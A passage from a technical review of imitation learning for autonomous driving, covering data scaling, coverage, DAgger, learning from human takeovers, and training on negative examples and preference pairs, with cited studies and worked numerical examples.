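NVIDIA's results were worse. Naumann and colleagues measured how far a simulated car drove before leaving the road in two highway scenarios with hardly any traffic. The distance increased up to 256 hours of training data, then stayed at around 1 km, although the fitted open-loop error fell by about another 16 percent between 256 and 8,192 hours. Two highway scenarios are a narrow test. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the plateau, since lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data. The researchers partly attribute the plateau to distribution shift, which more recordings of cars already in the middle of the lane would do little to correct.

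The best evidence that scale helps comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes using nearly half a million hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models received a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. As computing power increased, the open-loop training loss followed a power law plus a constant, and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell along a similar curve.

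Waymo increased the size of the network and the amount of data together, so the result doesn't show what more data would achieve alone. The best number of parameters for a given amount of computation grew as that amount to the power of 0.63, and the best number of training examples grew as that amount to the power of 0.44. With ten times the computation, a developer would use a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. NVIDIA tried enlarging the planning part of its network, but the car still left the road after about 1 km.

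Waymo counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. This is a reasonable test of general competence, but a policy that copied a harmless-looking human habit would pass it.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, ran a smaller experiment with Waymo's public data. They trained a simple imitation policy on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes, and its closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000, which is only 50 hours of driving. They then trained simple classifiers to read predictions about other vehicles from the network's internal signals. With more data, the policy became better at ignoring distant vehicles but still failed to identify the dangerous ones early enough before near-collisions. It also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles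 from the scene, although an emptier road should be easier. The extra data had not stopped it from relying on other traffic as a misleading cue.

More recordings can help a great deal when a policy lacks a skill altogether. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with openpilot's open-source lane-keeping model, which its developers did not design for turns at junctions. Training on driving logs raised the share of turns it completed in one simulator from 19 to 51 percent. A further stage, in which the policy drove and a teacher labelled the situations it reached, raised the share to 76 percent. The same study tested four leading models that planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully from recorded positions but passed only 9 to 68 percent when they had to drive the turns themselves, depending on the model and the simulator.

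### Quantity and coverage

An extra hour on a familiar motorway adds data but hardly increases coverage, the range of situations in the data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes how a single researcher widened the coverage in stages and watched what the policy learned to do. Kieto reports that roughly seven minutes of manual driving produced a policy that could follow the road, although about one run in ten ended in a collision. Kieto then collected several hours of more varied driving, and finally wrote a program to choose the routes.

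For every starting point on a map, the program worked out which manoeuvres were possible at the next junction. It placed the car slightly off centre, let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds and checked which manoeuvre the car had performed. It kept the recording only if that starting point still had too few examples of that manoeuvre. The final policy trained on 448 such recordings from two towns, about 3.3 hours in total.

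According to Kieto, this policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training data. It also drove in an unfamiliar town with wider, curved roads and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, even though it had trained on no dedicated recovery examples. The starting positions had been at most 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off, far less than the deviations it recovered from.

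These observations come from Kieto's own runs rather than a benchmark. The roads had no other traffic, and the policy received exact lane positions from the simulator. The amount of data also grew along with its coverage, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen hours of data can be enough for basic driving, which is worth testing before collecting thousands of hours.

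Balanced routes don't guarantee balanced training data. Although the program deliberately collected turns, 89 percent of the training examples showed straight driving, because most of each 30-second recording came before or after the junction. The autopilot also ignored traffic lights and signs while recording, so the program could have covered every junction on the map without collecting one example of a car stopping for a sign.

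### Collecting rare situations

A developer who knows where a policy is weak can collect more demonstrations of those situations. Zheng and colleagues chose two kinds of scenario that their policy handled badly and made them a larger share of a dataset fixed at 2 million demonstrations. For one of them, moving from a side road to a main road, they increased the number of examples from 643 to 2,569, and the average error fell from 0.786 to 0.593, or by about a quarter. By the study's general scaling law, reducing the average error across all scenarios by as much would take about 7 million more demonstrations. The reduction in this one scenario took 1,926 more examples, though the team measured only open-loop error.

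Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate the choice with a method called MOSAIC. They divide the available recordings into groups, for instance by city, and run small training experiments to estimate how much the policy's score improves with n more clips from each group:

gain(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

The constant a is the most that the group can add, and τ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. MOSAIC repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain. Suppose group A can add 2 points with τ = 1,000, and group B can add 1 point with τ = 200. The first clip from B adds about 0.005 points and the first from A only 0.002, so MOSAIC starts with B. After about 183 clips, another clip from B would add only as much as one from A, and MOSAIC then draws from both.

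Dimlioglu and colleagues report that MOSAIC matched a policy trained on all the available data while using 42 percent fewer clips. The method assumes that the gains from different groups of clips add up, and it optimises only for what the score measures. The team used EPDMS, which checks compliance with traffic lights but not stopping at stop signs, so a group full of careful stops would look no more valuable than one full of rolling stops.

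Collecting data to fix a specific problem can also succeed without improving ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues found that turning a car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction could make a policy fail a turn it otherwise completed. They collected recovery examples, in which the car starts away from its line and returns to it. After training on these, their policy recovered from 23 of 27 such disturbances, while a control policy trained for just as long on the old data recovered from 14. But it completed no more ordinary turns than the control in any of the three simulators. Without the control, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of longer training for a benefit of the new data.

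Some situations are hard to record on the road because they are rare or dangerous. *SimScale* (2025) proposes training planners on simulated camera views from detailed 3D reconstructions, as an alternative to costly real-world collection.

### When most drivers share the fault

The argument for more data is much weaker when the fault is common among the drivers, because more recordings of the same kind don't change how often it appears. If 99.5 percent of stops are rolling stops, increasing a random sample from 10,000 approaches to a million only reduces the standard error of that figure from 0.07 to 0.007 percentage points.

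The new demonstrations have to come from better drivers. In the earlier example, the data held a million approaches with 5,000 full stops. If the developer hired drivers who always stop, 990,000 more approaches would raise the share of full stops to half. Above that share, a policy that always takes its most probable option would stop. Twenty drivers who each pass 200 stop signs a day could record those approaches in about a year. Raising the share to 90 percent would take 8.95 million new approaches, or about 180 years of work for one driver.

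Hiring drivers to record more stops costs far more than reweighting, but it gives the policy a million different stops to learn from instead of the same 5,000 repeatedly. The hired drivers would also stop at empty intersections, where ordinary drivers almost never do. They would have to cover the same kinds of road as everyone else, or the policy might learn to stop only in the neighbourhoods where they drove.

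Waymo's dataset comes close to this arrangement, since the company's own safety drivers did all the driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also looked at a much cheaper source, the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had recorded. For predicting how Waymo's cars would move, ten miles of this observed driving were about as useful as two to three miles of the company's own. But those other drivers had no special training, so adding their driving to the dataset could bring back habits that the company's own drivers had avoided.

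## The case for learning from human takeovers

Recordings of excellent drivers rarely show the situations that a policy's own errors lead it into. When a supervising human takes the wheel, the car's log records one of those situations, roughly where the policy failed, and how the person responded. A manufacturer whose customers already supervise its software can collect these logs at little extra cost.

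### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy for compounding errors. It works in rounds:

1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
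3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 several times and keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

The earlier bound on the extra penalty, εT² for a drive of T steps, used the policy's error rate ε in the expert's situations. With DAgger, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Imagine that the expert takes over for the last step of the drive, then for the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each change replaces one of the policy's decisions with one of the expert's. The policy's decision is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong decision adds a penalty of at most u if the expert drives from then on. Over all T changes, the extra penalty is therefore at most

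uTε

Suppose the policy errs once per thousand steps and the expert needs five steps to undo a mistake, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The bound is then 0.5 for a 100-step drive and 1 for a 200-step drive, compared with 10 and 40 under the earlier bound. However, an equally low error rate is harder to reach in the situations the policy itself gets into, because they are more varied than the expert's.

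The argument also depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again. The formal guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, although developers usually stop after a few. The teacher-labelled stage of the LaWanle project was a form of DAgger.

### Letting the human decide when to take over

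A program can label any situation instantly, but people find this hard. In the simplest form of DAgger, a human expert would provide labels by turning a steering wheel that doesn't control the car. A driver correcting a drift normally turns the wheel slightly, feels the car respond and eases off. With the policy steering, the car may keep drifting, so the driver turns the wheel further and the exaggerated correction goes into the training data.

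Another form of DAgger switches control between the expert and the policy at random from one moment to the next. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the car seem slow to respond, so people change how they steer. In their version, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The human keeps full control until the car is safe again, then hands control back to the policy. Only the human's driving during the takeover goes into the training data.

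Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, which the policy had to weave between. All the policies started from 10,000 labelled moments of human driving, and each method added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. In a later test using a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never hit anything or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small for firm conclusions.

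The timing of the takeovers was also useful. The policy was a group of networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the human took over. They set a limit at the average disagreement in the last quarter of these takeovers. In simulation, drives that started in situations above the limit had 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that started below it.

### How to interpret a takeover

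Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary queue and the policy fails to slow down. The driver takes over when the car is 22.5 metres from the point where it has to stop, and brakes at 5 m/s². The table shows how hard the car would have had to brake if braking had started sooner.

| Time before the takeover | Distance left | Steady braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 60 m | 1.9 m/s² |
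| 2 s | 52.5 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 37.5 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0 s | 22.5 m | 5.0 m/s² |

If 3 m/s² is the hardest braking that passengers find comfortable, the driver took over one second late. A developer can draw three different conclusions from the log:

- **The human's action is a new demonstration.** The policy can learn to brake hard when it is 22.5 metres from a queue at this speed. HG-DAgger uses takeovers only in this way, so the policy learns how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it.
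- **The policy's last actions were wrong.** It should not have held its speed during the final second. The developer can make that action less likely or replace it with earlier braking.
- **The actions the human let pass were acceptable.** Until one second before the takeover, holding 15 m/s was fine, and the driver didn't intervene. Training on this approval could stop the policy from braking as soon as a queue comes into view.

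The log doesn't show when the driving became unacceptable. If that happened one second before the takeover, a developer who marks the last two seconds as wrong will include a second of acceptable driving, and one who marks only the last half second will count half a second of bad driving as approved.

### Methods that use the time before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, combine all three conclusions. They train a network to give every action in every situation a cost Q, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training tries to meet these conditions:

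- Q ≤ B for actions that the human let pass
- Q > B for the policy's last actions before a takeover
- a lower Q for the human's action during a takeover than for any alternative

B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to zero. When a cost breaks its condition, the loss is the size of the violation. In the example, if the network gave a cost of −0.3 to holding speed half a second before the takeover, the loss would be 0.3, and training would raise the cost. The developer decides how much of the driving before each takeover counts as bad.

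The policy only has to drive well enough that the human doesn't take over, not exactly as the human would. Spencer and colleagues report that their method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of human control, which is about one minute of driving. *Learning from Interventions*, an earlier paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, argues that copying only the human's part of the drive teaches the policy how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it.

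Two later methods from Bolei Zhou's research group apply a similar idea using reinforcement learning techniques, but without a hand-written reward. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization, 2022) raises the estimated value of the human's actions during a takeover and lowers the value of the actions the policy would have taken. It also discourages actions that lead to takeovers. Proxy value propagation (2023) assigns a value of +1 to the human's actions and −1 to the overruled actions. It then spreads these values to moments without a takeover, using a standard procedure that estimates an action's value from what happens next.

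*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 successor, predictive preference learning, which uses takeovers to derive preferences about the paths the policy would have followed next. The paper's own system, TakeVLA, improves SimLingo, a driving model that writes a short statement of its intended action before planning a path. PDM-Lite, the expert program in CARLA, stands in for the human and takes over for 2.5 seconds if the policy fails to slow down behind another car, is about to collide or gets stuck.

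The expert hadn't driven during the second before each takeover, so there was no correct path to copy. The researchers instead trained SimLingo to write a warning for that second, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision, and left the path uncorrected. Since SimLingo's path depends on the words it generates, the warning should also make it drive more cautiously.

In the first round of training, data from the takeovers themselves, combined with more urgent wording, raised the Driving Score on Bench2Drive from 84.79 to 86.73 and the average time to collision from 7.23 to 7.53 seconds. Adding the warnings for the one second before each takeover raised the score only to 87.25, but increased the time to collision to 7.99 seconds. The earlier supervision therefore mainly increased the safety margin, which the score hardly reflects. After three rounds, which also included reinforcement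 learning, the score was 89.72.

TakeVLA also reduced the inertia problem. SimLingo normally relies on a rule that makes the car creep forward after a long standstill. Without this rule, SimLingo scored 79.19 and timed out on 12.4 percent of the routes, while TakeVLA scored 86.44 and timed out on 9.2 percent.

Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover data in the training samples and got the best results at 20 percent. Training on takeover data alone gave the worst results, presumably because the model lost some of its ordinary driving ability.

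### When the expert's advice comes too late

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, tested whether following an expert's advice just before a collision would have prevented it (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026, *RoG-DAgger*). They let SimLingo drive in the CARLA simulator until it hit something, then calculated what would have happened if it had followed the plans of the expert, PDM-Lite, in the preceding moments. About 30 percent of those plans would still have ended in a collision.

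PDM-Lite usually responds to danger by braking along a fixed route, which fails when the car can't stop in time but could still steer round the obstacle. The researchers therefore added paths shifted to one side and, at junctions, the option of slowing down without stopping. They kept only plans that avoided a collision in a short simulation. They also limited the expert to road users that the policy's camera could see. If the vehicle responsible for a collision wasn't yet in view, they discarded the expert's advice for those moments, because it would have taught the policy to brake for no visible reason.

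In a separate set of drives, the expert took over close to the estimated point of no return, the last moment when the program could still find a safe plan. An earlier takeover would have kept the policy out of the situations it needed to learn from, and a later one would have been too late to avoid the collision. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that other drivers don't react.

The policy's success rate on Bench2Drive routes rose from 67.27 to 73.51 percent. When the researchers trained only on what happened after each takeover, the rate was 68.04 percent, so most of the improvement depended on supervision for the moments before it. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long, the Driving Score doubled from 22 to 44.

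Conventional DAgger with the unmodified PDM-Lite barely changed the policy's success rate, which ended at 66.66 percent. The modified expert improved the policy more, although it succeeded on only 82 percent of the routes itself, compared with 92 percent for PDM-Lite. The two methods also timed their takeovers differently, which may explain part of the difference in improvement.

Both studies used a program as the expert. A program reacts immediately and applies the same criteria every time, so human takeovers are probably harder to learn from.

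### Takeovers from production cars

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real takeovers. One corresponding author has an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan. The team used logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars automatically record the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8 percent of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 percent and avoiding obstacles for 22.3 percent. After removing logs with missing or broken data, the team had 11,162 takeovers to train on.

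They correct for late reactions by moving the human's manoeuvre earlier. For each moment before a takeover, they make five copies of the manoeuvre, starting between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds sooner. In the queue example, the copy that starts one second sooner begins braking 37.5 metres before the stopping point. It still brakes at the driver's original 5 m/s², which is uncomfortably hard, so the car stops 15 metres too early.

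Moving a manoeuvre in time can also make it dangerous. If a driver swerved round a parked van, the same swerve two seconds earlier might take the car over the kerb. The team therefore adds more candidates: the 32 paths the deployed model had considered and three random variations of each. A second network, the scorer, rates all the candidates for the scene.

In ordinary driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to favour the candidate closest to what the car did. In the last six seconds before a takeover, it learns mainly to rate the recorded path below the alternatives. The researchers can use a window this long because they judge complete six-second paths. It would be far too long for blaming single actions, since the driver in the example was only one second late. Five seconds before that takeover, the recorded path consists of five seconds at full speed and one of hard braking,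 which is a bad plan even though its first few seconds are harmless.

The researchers replace the recorded path only in those last six seconds, and only if another candidate scores clearly higher. This happened for about 34 percent of the training examples from this period. They then train the policy to imitate the revised set of paths, so it receives the feedback about what went wrong as better demonstrations.

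In testing, each version of the model drove in simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A version that only imitated the recorded takeovers served as a comparison.

| Type of scene | Deployed model | Imitating the takeovers | Revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
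| All 587 scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The overall figures correspond to 416, 442 and 479 successful drives. Plain imitation helped a lot with left turns but appeared to make the model slightly worse in two other types of scene. The revised paths improved all three types. Moving the corrections earlier was not enough by itself. The success rate was only 73.2 percent when the team left out the random variations of the model's own paths. Replacing the recorded path whenever any candidate scored higher was slightly worse than replacing it only when a candidate scored clearly higher, at 79.4 percent compared with 81.4 percent on the scenes used for that comparison.

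These results are good evidence that imitating takeovers exactly as they happened wastes part of their value, but weaker evidence about driving on public roads. Other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, and all the test scenes came from takeovers, so the tests could have missed a decline in ordinary driving. The success criteria that Ren and colleagues describe are mostly about collisions and might not detect a rolling stop.

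### Takeovers without a fault

Drivers also take over when the policy has done nothing wrong, for example to stop for petrol, get past a slow lorry or avoid a manoeuvre that makes them nervous. If the developer treats every takeover as a failure, the policy learns to avoid reasonable driving. Scripted experts can cause the same problem. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses an expert program that takes over whenever its steering differs from the policy's by more than a fixed amount, even if both steering choices would be safe.

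This problem grows as the policy improves. Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 trips through junctions, and drivers correct all of them but also take over 50 times for reasons of their own. Two thirds of the takeovers then correct a mistake. If a later version makes only ten mistakes in as many trips, and drivers still take over 50 times for other reasons, the proportion falls to one sixth. A filter that worked for one version may therefore be too lenient for the next.

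Some takeovers come with a reason, or the developer can infer one from what followed. For example, a driver who brakes hard and then lets the policy continue was probably avoiding something, but a driver who turns into a petrol station probably wasn't. Ren and colleagues keep the model's own paths among the candidates so that they don't have to sort takeovers by reason. The scorer can still choose the original plan if it was reasonable, but they don't report how often it does so correctly.

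### Habits that drivers tolerate

Takeovers are least useful for correcting a fault that the driver shares. Someone who usually rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does it. If only the 0.5 percent of drivers who always stop took over, 1,000 rolling stops would produce five takeovers. HG-DAgger would learn from those five corrections and make no use of the other 995 rolling stops. Expert Intervention Learning would train the policy as if those 995 were good enough, because no one intervened, so it could strengthen the habit even though it gets more information out of each takeover.

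A company could instead instruct its own test drivers to take over at every incomplete stop, including at empty intersections. They would still take over late, because a driver can't be sure the car will roll through until it reaches the line. At 5 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² would stop the car about 3 metres past the line. A policy that copied this correction directly would learn to stop inside the intersection. If the developer moved the correction 1.5 seconds earlier, as Ren and colleagues do with other manoeuvres, the car would stop about 30 centimetres before the line.

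## The case for training on examples of what not to do

Takeovers depend on a driver noticing the fault in time. A developer can also produce bad examples without a driver, for instance by drawing a path that clips the kerb, checking it with a program and training the policy to avoid it. Supporters of this approach argue that demonstrations leave out much of what a driver knows. A recording shows one path that worked, but not which neighbouring paths would also have worked and which would have ended in a crash. The imitation loss doesn't supply this information. Shang, Chen and colleagues point out in *DriveDPO* (2025) that it penalises a dangerous deviation no more than a harmless one of the same size.

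Failures are also easier to define than good driving. The best way past a parked van depends on the speed, the width of the road and the oncoming traffic, and two good drivers may choose differently. Both would reject a path that hits the van, and a program can detect such a path without having to work out the best one.

### Invented mistakes

Researchers at Waymo tried an early form of this idea in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They trained a policy on 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 continuous days. The network received a view from above with other road users drawn as boxes, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. Plain imitation still wasn't enough. On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, for example, the car got stuck or hit the vehicle when it could have edged past.

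The recordings contained no collisions, so the team created examples of them. They took a recorded path, moved a point in the middle by up to half a metre along each axis and changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the original start, the new point and the original end. They discarded paths with impractically sharp bends but kept those that left the road or ran through another vehicle. Each altered example had a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

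By themselves, the altered paths mainly teach recovery, because they end back on the original line. The team also added penalties for bad outcomes to the imitation loss. The penalty for collisions is

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where the sum covers all W × H pixels of the view from above. B is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover a pixel at a given future moment. Obj is 1 where another road user will be and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives a 30 percent chance of covering each of 50 pixels that belong to a parked van, the sum is 15. For a path that clears the van, it is zero. In the original recordings this penalty would have had little to correct, since the expert never came close to hitting anyone.

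Bansal and colleagues report that the final model drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. They also had to counter the copycat problem, since the network might otherwise have learned to stop at a sign only if the car was already slowing down. To prevent this, they removed the car's past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current one.

### Ratings from the back seat

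Beck, Littman and Papakipos (*ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, 2019) had a person make mistakes on purpose instead of relying on an unfinished policy to make them. In a simulator, the driver recorded 20 minutes of good lane-keeping, 20 minutes of swerving, and 20 minutes of moving to one side of the road, staying there and coming back. A critic then turned a separate steering wheel to show which way and how far the driver should have corrected the steering.

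A program scaled these corrections so that the largest had a size of 1, and converted each into a rating. If the car was already steering in the direction of the correction, a correction of size 0.3 gave a rating of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the car was steering the other way, the rating was −0.3. The loss for each example was

f × (θ − θ̂)²

where f is the rating, θ the recorded steering angle and θ̂ the policy's. With f = 1, this is the ordinary squared error. With a negative f, the loss falls as the policy's angle moves away from the recorded one.

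Policies trained this way drove over 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as policies trained only on the positively rated examples. This is an average over three training runs with eight drives each, all in a simple lane-following task. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a larger effect. In an earlier comparison, raising it extended the drives from about 6 seconds to at least 30.

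### Why a reversed loss needs a limit

Beck and colleagues also explain the main danger of negative examples. The squared error of a good example can't fall below zero, but a negative example reverses the error's sign, so the loss has no lower limit. Every step away from the bad action lowers the loss further, even if the policy was never going to take that action. Suppose the only recorded angle for a situation is −1, its rating is −1 and the correct angle is +1. If the policy currently predicts −2, training pushes it towards −3, away from the correct answer.

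Adding good examples helps only if they outweigh the bad ones. Imagine an expert's path at position 0 and a bad path 0.8 metres to the right. If the bad path has weight w, the loss for a prediction at position x is

x² − w(x − 0.8)²

For w below 1, the lowest value is at x = −0.8w/(1 − w), which gives these results:

| Weight of the bad path | Best-fitting position |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 m to the left |
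| 0.5 | 0.8 m to the left |
| 0.9 | 7.2 m to the left |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At a weight of 0.5, the policy already drives as far left of the expert's path as the bad path was to the right, and at 0.9 it is probably off the road.

A policy that assigns probabilities to a list of options has the same problem. Reversing the cross-entropy loss means minimising log q, where q is the probability of the bad option, and log q falls without limit as q approaches zero. The downward push on the option's score hardly weakens, even when q is negligible. The loss also doesn't specify which options should gain the probability that the bad one loses, so some of it may go to an even worse option.

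One remedy is to give bad examples a small weight, which Beck and colleagues allowed for, but many bad examples may still outweigh a single good one in some situations. Their network could only output angles within the steering range, which probably kept the loss bounded. They also tried a loss that flattens out with distance from the bad action, but training did not converge until they cut the weight of the negative examples to a tenth.

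A margin is more reliable. The loss becomes zero once the prediction is far enough from the bad action, so training stops pushing it further away. Expert Intervention Learning does this with a threshold on an action's cost. Waymo's collision penalty also has a natural floor, because the overlap between two vehicles can't be less than zero. Another approach is to compare the policy with a frozen copy of itself, called a reference model, and push less as the two diverge.

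### Accepting any safe path

A developer can also avoid the reversed loss by raising the probability of everything that isn't a failure. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Canada did this in *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024), using a planner that chooses from a set of candidate paths. They first trained the planner by imitation, then let it drive through 12-second scenes from recordings made in CARLA. Whenever it chose an invalid path, such as one that left the road, hit someone, ran a red light or left the car stuck, they saved the situations from that scene.

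Nobody recorded what an expert would have done in these situations. But a program can check every candidate against the recorded movements of the other road users. The validity loss is

−log Σ P(τ), summed over all valid candidates τ

Suppose the planner gives a colliding path a probability of 0.6 and three safe paths 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The safe paths total 0.4, so the loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. The loss falls to 0.05 once that total reaches 0.95, regardless of how it is divided among the safe paths, and cannot go below zero. To preserve what the planner had already learned, the team kept training it on expert recordings, using two for every failure example.

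They tested the planner on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, with exact information about the scene from the simulator.

| Training | Driving Score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.96 | 48.69% |
| Validity loss on expert recordings | 60.01 | 49.23% |
| Validity loss on the planner's failures | 77.30 | 72.25% |
| Expert program that made the recordings | 82.37 | 84.29% |

The new loss did almost nothing when the team applied it to the expert's recordings. Nearly all of the improvement depended on training in situations where the planner had failed, which is also the main idea behind DAgger. Arasteh and colleagues didn't test having the expert program supply its own paths for the same failures. So their results show that a policy can learn from its failures without an expert, but not that rejecting bad paths works better than demonstrating good ones.

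The imitation loss jumped when the validity training began and never returned to its earlier level. The planner's driving improved even as it moved away from the expert's exact paths, as one would expect if many nearby paths are equally safe.

The validity check has two main weaknesses. It assumes that other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. It also covers only the next three seconds, so it can approve a path that takes the car up to a construction site with no safe way to continue.

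### Preference pairs

The validity loss treats all safe paths as equally good. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer can also express that one path is better than another. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for language models. Each training example consists of a situation, a preferred path y⁺ and a rejected path y⁻, and the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

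Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model, usually frozen after imitation learning. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Before training, the policy and the reference model agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred path a probability of 0.3 and the rejected path 0.2, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.05. The preferred path is now 1.33 times as likely as before, and the rejected path is a quarter as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 1.67, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.613. As the difference grows, the loss approaches zero and training changes the policy less.

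With a small β, the push fades slowly. At β = 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities must grow by a factor of 59,049 before the push falls to half its initial strength. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the preferred path became half as likely and the rejected path a hundredth as likely, the loss would still fall, to 0.517, and some third path would gain the lost probability. Developers therefore often combine DPO with another loss that keeps the policy close to good driving.

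The pairs can come from takeovers, as in TakeAD, or from a program that scores candidate paths. According to Yang and colleagues, the choice of pairs is the central design decision, because a policy learns little from a comparison with no real trade-off. For example, few policies need training to choose a path along the road over one into a building.

### Rejecting paths that look human

DriveDPO selects pairs in which the rejected path resembles good driving. Its policy assigns a probability to each of 8,192 candidate paths, which the researchers obtained by grouping recorded human driving into clusters. They rate the paths with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), the predecessor of EPDMS:

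PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC are multipliers, a path that leaves the road completely scores zero, however comfortable it is.

In the first of two training stages, the policy learns a target distribution in which each path's probability is proportional to its PDMS multiplied by the 0.1 power of its similarity to the human path. The low power gives safety far more influence than similarity. If two paths have the same nonzero PDMS but one is a hundredth as similar to the human path, it still gets 63 percent of the other's probability, while any path with a PDMS of zero gets none.

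Shang and colleagues compared policies trained on the human paths, the rules, or both. On the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the policy that learned only from the human paths scored 82.5 out of 100. The one that learned only from the rules scored 87.2, but it drove aggressively and did worse at avoiding collisions. The policy that learned from both scored 88.8.

The second stage uses DPO. The program samples 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred path is the one with the highest probability under the combined target, and the rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3.

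| Second stage | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8 |
| DPO, rejecting the path with the lowest probability in the target | 89.3 |
| DPO, rejecting the unsafe path closest to the preferred one | 89.7 |
| DPO, rejecting the unsafe path closest to the human one | 90.0 |

Choosing more instructive bad examples added 0.4 to 0.7 points to the 0.5-point gain from ordinary pairs. These gains are small, but they support the claim that near misses are more useful than obvious mistakes. Ordinary pairs reduced both collisions and progress, and near misses reversed the loss of progress. The DPO stage also kept the training loss from the first stage and added a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the DPO objective was not the only one in use.

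The advantage was less clear when the policy drove for itself. On Bench2Drive, DriveDPO had a Driving Score of 62.02 and completed 30.62 percent of routes successfully, only slightly ahead of an older imitation-trained policy with 59.90 and 30.00 percent. The camera version of Huawei's planner scored 73.29 on the same routes. It had also trained on failures from its own driving, but its demonstrations were different from DriveDPO's, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the method alone.

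Preference pairs could in principle correct a rolling stop without any new recordings. If a policy stops at 0.5 percent of stop signs, about five of 1,024 paths drawn from its distribution would stop, and a program could mark one of these as preferred and a rolling path as rejected. To stop 90 percent of the time, the policy would have to increase the ratio of stopping to rolling by a factor of 1,791, the same as the weight each full stop needed under reweighting. With β = 0.1, the push from DPO would still have 64 percent of its initial strength at that point.

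DriveDPO itself wouldn't make this correction, because PDMS doesn't check for stop signs. A path that rolls safely through a stop sign can get full marks, while one that stands still for all four seconds can lose all its marks for progress and score 7/12 (0.58). The developer would first have to add a rule about stop signs to the score.

### Generating near misses

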